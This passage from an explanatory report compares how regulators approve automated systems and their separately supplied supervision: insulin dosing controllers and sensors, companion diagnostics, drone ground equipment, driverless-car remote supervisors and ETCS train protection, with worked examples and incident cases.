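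Patients still couldn't use the app, as Tidepool's founder, Howard Look, wrote in *Tidepool Loop has received FDA clearance*. Later that year Tidepool lost two prospective partners. DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop* reports that Medtronic and Tidepool stopped developing a compatible pump, and that Insulet was devoting its resources to its own Omnipod products. Both companies had their own controllers, so they had little commercial reason to help a rival one.

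DEKA was the partner that followed through. The FDA had cleared its first interoperable pump without naming any dosing controller. According to Innolitics, DEKA rewrote the algorithm from Tidepool's app in another programming language, built it into the pump instead of connecting the pump to the app, and received a separate clearance under the name DEKA Loop on 13 March 2024.

The clinical evidence for Tidepool Loop could support DEKA Loop only if the two programs behaved identically. The FDA's decision summary for DEKA Loop describes how DEKA tested this:

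- It compared the two programs piece by piece, with tests that ran every line of code.
- It gave both programs 25 fixed sets of inputs. Their recommended meal and correction doses matched completely, and their background rates agreed to 99.97 percent.
- It ran 15 scenarios of 24 hours each with a simulated patient, including meals, exercise and loss of the sensor signal.
- It ran about a million random 24-hour scenarios. The results were equivalent in 99.76 percent of them.

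The remaining 0.24 percent amounts to about 2,400 simulated days. DEKA traced the discrepancies to slight differences in how the two processors rounded numbers, which occasionally put a value on the other side of a fixed threshold and made the simulations diverge. These tests are strong evidence that DEKA copied the algorithm correctly, but comparing two copies cannot reveal a flaw in the original.

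The FDA had doubts about how Tidepool Loop would perform in a wider population and had planned to order a study of patients after the product went on sale. By March 2024 nobody had sold it, so the study had not begun. The same doubts carried over to DEKA Loop, and the FDA decided to order a study of it too.

Sequel Med Tech began selling the pump, with the algorithm inside, as the twiist system in July 2025, almost two and a half years after the original clearance. A regulator can therefore approve a controller before it has a partner, but the approval does not oblige any pump maker to cooperate. The rule may even give pump makers more leverage, because the controller's maker needs them to share specifications and help investigate faults.

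The product patients eventually bought was also less modular than the clearances suggest. DEKA Loop works only with pumps and sensors that DEKA has validated, and at clearance it supported one of each. The separate approvals mainly saved DEKA from repeating the clinical study.

### Conventional algorithms with some adaptation

The controllers named here are conventional algorithms, and none is publicly described as using a neural network or any other model trained on data from many patients. Loop, for example, predicts glucose up to six hours ahead from recent readings, past insulin, meals and settings chosen with a doctor. Ignoring food, if a patient's glucose is 190 mg/dL, 1.5 units of insulin are still active and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the predicted value is 190 − 1.5 × 40 = 130 mg/dL. Reaching a target of 110 mg/dL would take another half unit.

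SmartGuard, SmartAdjust and iLet adapt to each patient, for instance by adjusting an estimate of how much insulin that person needs. This adaptation, which marketers sometimes call learning, changes a few quantities in equations that engineers wrote, so it is much easier to analyse than a neural network with millions of trained weights.

The FDA's rule defines a controller by its function, so a learned controller could apply under the same conditions. The record so far provides evidence about linking approvals, but little about whether those conditions would suffice for a primary controller that nobody can fully verify. The evidence is incomplete even for conventional controllers. SmartAdjust's main study followed 240 people for 13 weeks, or about 60 person-years, and recorded three cases of severe low blood sugar. The true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 15 cases per 100 person-years.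 The FDA acknowledged that the study was too small to compare the rates of such events, and said it would order another after the product went on sale.

### When the connection causes harm

The clearest example of a recall involving a link between devices is that of Tandem's t:connect app, which lets patients control a t:slim X2 pump from a phone. Version 2.7 for the iPhone could crash repeatedly, and the phone restarted it each time. The extra Bluetooth traffic from these restarts drained the pump's battery, so the pump shut down sooner than the patient expected. The recall covered 85,863 users' devices. By 15 April 2024 Tandem had received 224 reports of injury and none of death.

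That is about one reported injury for every 380 devices, though some injuries may have had other causes and others may have gone unreported. A preprogrammed delivery rate protects patients when the phone stops communicating, but it did not help here because the phone communicated so much that it disabled the whole pump, including this fallback. A pump could guard against this by limiting how often it responds to the phone and reserving some of its battery for basic delivery.

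Phones are awkward companion units. In February 2025 the FDA warned that it had received reports of patients missing alerts from diabetes devices on their phones, sometimes after a settings change or an operating system update. It said missed alerts might have contributed to serious harm, including deaths. A controller's maker must specify which phones and operating systems it supports, but phone makers can change their products without the FDA's permission.

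An incorrect message can be more dangerous than a missing one. In May 2019 the FDA described a patient who had used an unauthorised app to convert a cleared sensor's signal into glucose values. The app repeatedly sent an automated dosing system values that were too high, and the system gave the patient an overdose that needed medical treatment. A heartbeat signal would not have revealed the problem, because every message arrived.

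A cleared sensor can also give false readings. In November 2025 Abbott warned customers that some of roughly three million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States gave falsely low readings for long periods. It had received 736 reports of serious injury worldwide and seven of death. Those totals include people who dosed insulin themselves and do not separate out those who used an automated system. Several controllers, including the one in twiist, accept the Libre 3 Plus, and a controller that acts on a falsely low reading will withhold insulin. If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL when the true value is 160, the patient from the earlier example would be at 280 after three hours without insulin.

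One faulty production line can thus affect patients who use controllers from several makers, just as a fault in a shared cloud service can stop a whole fleet of cars. Type approval makes this more likely because it encourages many products to use the same few sensors. It also makes it easier for patients to switch away from a faulty sensor, at least if their controller already accepts a second maker's sensor.

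### Medicines that wait for a test

The FDA has an older form of linked approval, which pairs a medicine with a *companion diagnostic*, a test that doctors need to use that medicine safely and effectively. The melanoma drug vemurafenib, for instance, works against tumours with a certain mutation in the BRAF gene. In August 2011 the FDA approved the drug and a test for the mutation on the same day.

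Under the FDA's 2014 guidance, the agency should generally not approve a medicine that needs such a test until the test is ready. It can make an exception for a serious or life-threatening disease with no satisfactory alternative treatment, if the medicine's benefits clearly outweigh the risks of having no approved test. The FDA approved the cancer drug larotrectinib in November 2018 without a companion diagnostic, and approved the first one in October 2020. Doctors relied on other laboratory tests in the meantime.

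The safety argument for the medicine depends on the test much as a controller's depends on its sensor. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 patients have the mutation, and the test is right for 95 percent of patients who have it and 95 percent of those who don't. It would correctly select 95 patients but also select 45 without the mutation. About a third of those treated would face the side effects with little prospect of benefit, even though the medicine is exactly as the FDA approved it. Replacing the test raises the same question as replacing a sensor. The new test's maker may have to re-examine stored samples from the original trial to show that the new test would have selected the same patients.

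A companion diagnostic differs from a monitor once treatment begins. The diagnostic typically gives its result before the first dose, and that result usually remains useful even if the laboratory closes the next day. A monitor has to keep producing results, so its approval must also cover late results, lost connections and the fallback. A missing test delays treatment for new patients, which can lead to deaths, but it does not leave a machine running with only partial control. The exception made for larotrectinib would therefore be a poor precedent for letting an AI system operate before its monitor is ready, unless the system had some other tested way to reach a safe state.

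## Drones, driverless cars and trains with separately approved supervision

A vehicle may need supervision for its whole journey, whereas a medicine may need only one test result before treatment. The supervising equipment is often on the ground, serves many vehicles and belongs to someone else. Regulators of drones, driverless cars and trains have therefore each had to decide what a vehicle's approval covers.

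### Drones and their ground equipment

A type certificate is an aviation regulator's approval of an aircraft's design. In July 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that the certificate for a low-risk drone would cover only the drone. The parts of the system that stay on the ground, such as the control station and the communication links, are called *associated elements*. The FAA approves their use by setting limits on how the drone may operate.

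*Safety Assurance of Ground-Based Associated Elements of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022), a paper that the United States presented to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, gives two main reasons for not treating ground systems as part of a drone's design. First, a single fleet-management program may serve many drones, and if it were part of each drone's design, every change to it would have to go into every drone's maintenance records. For 50 drones and monthly updates, that would mean 600 entries a year. Second, the FAA wrote its production and maintenance rules for aircraft that carry all their safety equipment on board, so those rules are a poor fit for cloud computers and mobile networks.

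The applicant still has to describe the ground equipment. The process works roughly like this:

1. The applicant specifies every aspect of the associated elements that could affect the drone's airworthiness.
2. It tests the drone with ground equipment that only just meets the specification.
3. The FAA writes either the specific equipment or the minimum specification into the type certificate's data sheet and the flight manual, as an operating limitation.
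4. When an operator seeks permission for particular flights, the FAA considers the whole system and can add conditions.

The FAA applied this policy to the Wingcopter 198 US, a delivery drone weighing up to 53 pounds, in criteria published in the Federal Register in March 2022. Wingcopter planned for one pilot to operate up to 20 drones, out of the pilot's sight and over people. Suppose Wingcopter's specification allows a command up to one second to reach the drone. The drone flies 36 metres in that second at its maximum cruise speed of 70 knots, so the tests have to show that it is safe with that delay. An operator could later switch to a faster link without affecting the type certificate, but a link that takes two seconds would breach the operating limitation.

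The drone itself must be designed to carry out a planned action on its own if it loses the link, and it must not take off when the link is too poor.

In comments to the FAA, the Air Line Pilots Association and two individuals asked for requirements on what the control station displays, its physical security, the transfer of control between pilots and the effects on pilots of long periods with little to do. NUAIR, a drone research alliance, wanted the FAA to classify the station as critical to flight. The FAA instead removed the station from the design approval and moved the requirement for pilot alerts into the specification the applicant supplies.

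The FAA compares this to aviation fuel, which a type certificate also lists as a specification. The comparison works well for a radio link, because engineers can measure its delay and reliability, but less well for a control station. A station could meet every stated limit and still have a confusing screen that leads a tired pilot to send a command to the wrong drone. Its software can also change, whereas fuel that meets the same specification will behave the same from year to year.

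A shared station also creates a risk of common-cause failure. If it fails while controlling 20 drones, all 20 may fly to the same landing pad. Suppose the pad can take one drone every two minutes and each drone arrives with 12 minutes of power left. Only six can land there, and the other 14 need another place to land. A test with one drone would not reveal this problem. The FAA can address it when approving the operation, for example by limiting the number of drones per station, but only if someone identifies the problem by then.

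The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes more of the ground equipment in its design approval. For drones in the EU's *certified* category, which covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, the approval includes the "control and monitoring unit" that the pilot uses. The certification authority therefore oversees changes to that unit's design. The unit's definition excludes the infrastructure supporting the communication link, so even EASA's approval does not cover a mobile network.

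The difference is smaller for ordinary deliveries. Many fall into a lower-risk European category, where the operator needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment but the drone often needs no type certificate. EASA had criticised the FAA's original proposal for the Wingcopter's control station as too prescriptive, because the pilot of a highly automated drone may not need to see everything on the FAA's list.

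In August 2025 the FAA proposed another arrangement for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted standards instead of obtaining type certificates. Companies that provide certain automated data services, such as checking that drones' planned routes do not conflict, would need their own FAA certificates. The FAA could then examine each service once instead of repeating the examination for every operator that uses it. Separate certification would suit a service with hundreds of customers, since one error in checking a route could endanger drones from several companies.

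### Germany's two approvals and its technical supervisor

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a German transport ministry ordinance, requires one approval that a driverless car works and another for where it may drive.

The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, licenses the vehicle. It examines the manufacturer's safety concept, operating manual and description of what the car can do. The car's keeper, usually the company that runs it, then chooses an operating area and applies for a permit. The state normally designates the authority responsible for the area, though on federal trunk roads the federal government's road company can be responsible.

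The area authority relies on the KBA's licence to establish what the car can do. It decides whether the car, as licensed, can handle the roads in the area without putting people at significantly more risk than ordinary local traffic does. It also checks the supervision. The keeper must declare that it has the necessary staff and equipment, and must prove that somebody can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the automated driving at any time within the area.

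That proof depends on the local radio coverage as well as on the car. If a proposed route includes a 200-metre stretch without a signal, a car travelling at 50 km/h would be out of contact for about 14 seconds. The keeper would have to improve the coverage, guarantee contact another way or leave that street out of the application. The KBA could not have found this gap when it licensed the car, because it did not know where the car would drive.

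A *technical supervisor* approves manoeuvres but does not drive the car or have to watch it constantly. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and passing it would mean crossing a solid line. The car stops, proposes a way past and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. Even if the supervisor approves the manoeuvre, Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the car not to carry it out if doing so would endanger somebody, such as a cyclist the supervisor has not seen.

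If the radio link fails, the act requires the car to put itself into a minimal-risk state. In 2021, a committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, proposed defining this as a state in which the car stops in the safest place possible and switches on its hazard lights. The car must therefore be able to find such a place on its own, instead of stopping in its lane like the cars in Wuhan.

The KBA must approve any change to the licensed vehicle before anyone uses it. If the KBA revokes the licence, the car may not drive on public roads, even if its area permit is formally still in force. The KBA must also inform the area authority. Even an approved update can make a permitted area unsuitable, for instance if the new software can no longer handle heavy rain.

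The area authority does not have to consider unforeseeable circumstances, such as those resulting from *force majeure*. This is understandable, but it excludes some of the situations in which supervision is most likely to fail. Since the San Francisco blackout, a city-wide power cut is foreseeable, and an authority would be wise to ask what the fleet would do in one.

Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital-industry association, calls for one central body, such as the KBA, to issue the area permits. It also recommends simpler procedures for enlarging an area that already has a permit. With a single permitting body, a company that now deals with authorities in several states would probably get more consistent decisions. That body would still need local advice on conditions that maps don't show, such as which streets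 fill with schoolchildren at one o'clock.

Germany has little experience from which to judge how well its system works. No Level 3 or Level 4 systems had entered the German market in significant numbers by May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The studies and companies the report cites attribute this mainly to the lack of internationally harmonised rules. EU type approval, which is valid in every member state, was available for Level 4 vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500.

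### Britain's authorised vehicles and licensed operators

*Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary, describes how Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two organisations. The *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle behaves while it drives itself. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a *licensed no-user-in-charge operator* must detect and respond to problems during the journey.

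Suppose a car stops in the middle of a junction when the traffic lights fail, and nobody deals with it for an hour. The self-driving entity has to explain why the car stopped there, and the operator has to explain the delay. Responsibility is harder to assign if a remote helper told the car to enter the junction, because the operator employed the helper but the self-driving entity built a car that accepted the instruction. Investigators would need a record of what the helper saw, similar to an insulin pump's record of commands and deliveries.

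A car can lawfully make journeys without a user in charge only if it is authorised for them and a licensed operator oversees it. Close supervision by the operator cannot make up for a missing authorisation. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car does not drive well enough. The operator has to remain competent, financially sound and ready to oversee its journeys. If it goes bankrupt, the cars cannot continue these journeys without a replacement operator, even if they still drive as well as before.

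The full British system is not yet in force, but a separate permit scheme for pilot passenger services has started. A permit does not make its holder either of the two organisations.

### What draft UN Regulation No. 185 approves

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted a draft regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026. Under the formal notice (United Nations, 2026), it will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object in the six months from 30 July 2026. UN News had reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that it was expected to enter into force about a month after adoption.

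The draft covers the approval of motor vehicles "with regard to their Automated Driving Systems". It applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. The draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

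An authority in one country examines this evidence, and the other countries that apply the regulation recognise its approval. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by lawyers, contrasts this with a parallel global technical regulation. That regulation does not bind countries such as the United States, China and Canada, but they can use it as a template for their own rules.

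The draft is much less clear about the people who help from a distance. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, counted 19 references to remote activities in the draft and found that it defines only one, "remote termination". WMG's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) asks the UN group to distinguish between monitoring, assistance and intervention, and to state which of them the regulation covers.

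The group drafting the official guidance had not agreed on definitions. Under a proposal summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" would mean the same thing. Both would refer to situations where a system needs help with a tactical decision, such as which way to pass an obstacle, but continues to do all the driving. DGITM's *Remote intervention* (2024), a document from the French transport ministry, quotes a similar limit in EU law, under which a remote intervention operator may not drive the vehicle.

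Under the draft, a "fallback user", the person who takes over when the system asks, must be inside the vehicle, so a manufacturer cannot satisfy the requirement by naming someone in a remote centre. An empty car needs its own way to reach what the draft calls a mitigated risk condition.

A safety case may still rely on remote help in other ways, which could cause trouble when a car crosses a border. Suppose the safety case assumes that a remote order to stop arrives within 0.3 seconds, but in another country it takes 0.8 seconds. At 15 m/s, the car travels an extra 7.5 metres before it responds. The second country may recognise the vehicle's approval even though this assumption is false there. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive an approval, and the British representative replied that they apply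 only to those that grant one. A country that recognises an approval therefore has good reason to check the remote service under its own operating rules, as Germany does with its area permits.

### Trains that drive themselves under separate protection

Railways have the longest experience of using one system to drive a train and another to keep it safe. *Automatic train operation* (ATO) controls the power and brakes to keep the train on time and save energy. A separate *automatic train protection* system enforces the speed limit and the point beyond which the train may not go. On European main lines, this protection system is the European Train Control System (ETCS).

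The trackside part of ETCS sends the train a *movement authority*, which is permission to travel as far as a certain point. An onboard computer continuously calculates the distance the train needs to stop and applies the brakes if the ATO or a driver does not brake in time. This is the switching rule of Simplex, with the brakes as the fallback. In the earlier braking example, the train travelling at 160 km/h needs 1,457 metres to stop if its brakes act after a delay of 5 seconds and slow it at 0.8 m/s². If its authority ends in 6 kilometres, the ATO can run at full speed for about 4.5 kilometres before the onboard computer applies the brakes, regardless of what the ATO commands.

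Engineers build the protection to the highest safety level in the railway standards, which requires each function to average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. When a driver remains in the cab, the ATO can meet a much lower standard because the safety argument does not depend on the ATO. In principle, a railway could replace the ATO with a learned controller and keep the same protection, though a poorly performing controller would cause more emergency braking.

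### Approving the train, the track and the pair

European rules divide the assessment into stages:

1. Independent organisations called notified bodies check the main components, such as the onboard computer and the trackside radio equipment, against common European specifications.
2. Notified bodies then check the complete onboard installation and the complete trackside installation separately.
3. The European Union Agency for Railways or a national safety authority authorises the train. A national authority authorises the trackside installation, after the European agency has reviewed the plans for its ETCS equipment.
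4. The company seeking approval for the train shows that its ETCS and radio equipment work with the equipment on the lines where it will run. The infrastructure manager, which runs the track, specifies the necessary checks.
5. Before using a route, the train operator confirms that the train is compatible with it.

The compatibility checks are needed because the specifications have had several versions and leave some choices to the designer, so two products can each comply and still not work together. Infrastructure managers can reduce the work by grouping similar lines. If 12 lines fall into three types, a new train needs three sets of checks instead of 12. A change to the trackside software may mean repeating some of these checks for every affected type of train.

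This is close to the stepwise method recommended earlier for the forklift and its laser monitor. It suits railways because an engineer can specify a movement authority exactly and test how each unit handles it.

Each side still relies on information from the other. The trackside equipment depends on the train obeying its authority, and the onboard computer can ensure that only if it has correct data about the brakes. If someone enters a braking rate of 0.8 m/s² for the train in the example, but its brakes achieve only 0.6, it needs 1,868 metres to stop instead of 1,457. Without a safety margin, it would pass the end of its authority at 80 km/h.

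### When train protection is lost or wrong

If the radio link fails, the train still has its last movement authority. The railway decides in advance how long a train may go without a valid message, and whether it then brakes or continues to the end of its authority. In the example, a train with 6 kilometres of authority left when it lost contact could continue for about 100 seconds before it had to brake.

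A train's stored permission to proceed goes out of date more slowly than a car's stored braking plan because the signalling system reserves the track ahead and keeps other trains off it, whereas a cyclist can enter a car's path at any time. The permission can still become dangerous if a signaller needs to withdraw it in an emergency and can't reach the train, which is a good reason to limit how long a train may run without contact.

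If the onboard protection computer detects a serious fault in itself, it applies the emergency brake. The ATO can't drive the train without a working protection computer. Staff may then isolate the faulty equipment and move the train under special operating rules, usually slowly. A 20-kilometre trip takes 30 minutes at 40 km/h, compared with seven and a half minutes at 160 km/h. The final fallback is therefore a driver and a signaller following a procedure, so an unstaffed train needs some other way to clear the line.

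Wrong information is harder to deal with. On 20 October 2017, trains on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales ran without temporary speed limits because the ETCS trackside computer had lost them during a restart. The signallers' screens showed the limits as still in place. One train travelled at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, and an ATO would have received no instruction to slow down either. The limit was meant to give people at level crossings enough warning, and someone who could see 300 metres along the track would have had about 13 seconds before the train arrived instead of 36. Nobody was hurt, and the problem was discovered because a driver noticed that the limit was missing from the cab display.

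In June 2009, a Metro train under automatic operation in Washington, D.C., hit a stationary train, killing nine people. The trackside equipment had failed to detect the stationary train, so the protection system treated the track as clear. Technicians had replaced part of that equipment five days earlier. Metro went back to manual driving and did not begin to restore automatic operation until December 2024.

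Train protection also covers only some dangers. ETCS prevents a train from exceeding its limits, but it does not detect a fallen tree or a child on the track. On most main lines the driver watches for obstacles, while many driverless metros rely on fences, tunnels and platform doors to keep the track clear. If a railway removes the driver from an open line and uses a learned system to detect obstacles, that system becomes part of the safety function. ETCS cannot correct the learned system's mistakes, so the railway would face the same difficulty as the maker of a driverless car.

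The three fields approve supervision differently mainly because it does a different job in each. A drone's radio link and a train's movement authority can be specified exactly, but a driverless car's remote helper has to exercise judgement, so regulators pay more attention to the organisation that employs the helper and the places where its cars drive.

| | Drones | Driverless cars | Trains |
|---|---|---|---|
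| Who approves the vehicle? | US: the FAA. EU: EASA, including the control unit in the certified category. | Germany: the KBA. Britain: the government, which authorises the vehicle and names the entity responsible for its driving. | EU: the railway agency or a national safety authority. |
| Who approves the supervision? | US: the FAA, through operating limits and permissions. | Germany: the area authority checks the keeper's arrangements. Britain: the operator needs a licence. | EU: notified bodies assess the trackside equipment and a national authority authorises it. |
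| What does the vehicle's approval assume? | The ground equipment meets the stated specification. | Somebody competent is available to help, and the link works well enough. | The trackside equipment sends correct limits. |
| What does the approval of the supervision assume? | The drone can carry out its planned action alone. | The car can do the driving that its approval describes. | The train obeys its limits and has correct brake data. |
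| What if the supervision changes? | The type certificate stands if the new equipment meets the specification. | The keeper or operator must still meet the conditions of its permit or licence. | Affected trains may need new compatibility checks. |
| What if the supervision fails? | The drone carries out its planned action. | Germany: the car stops by itself in the safest place possible. | The train brakes at once or by the end of its authority, depending on the failure. |
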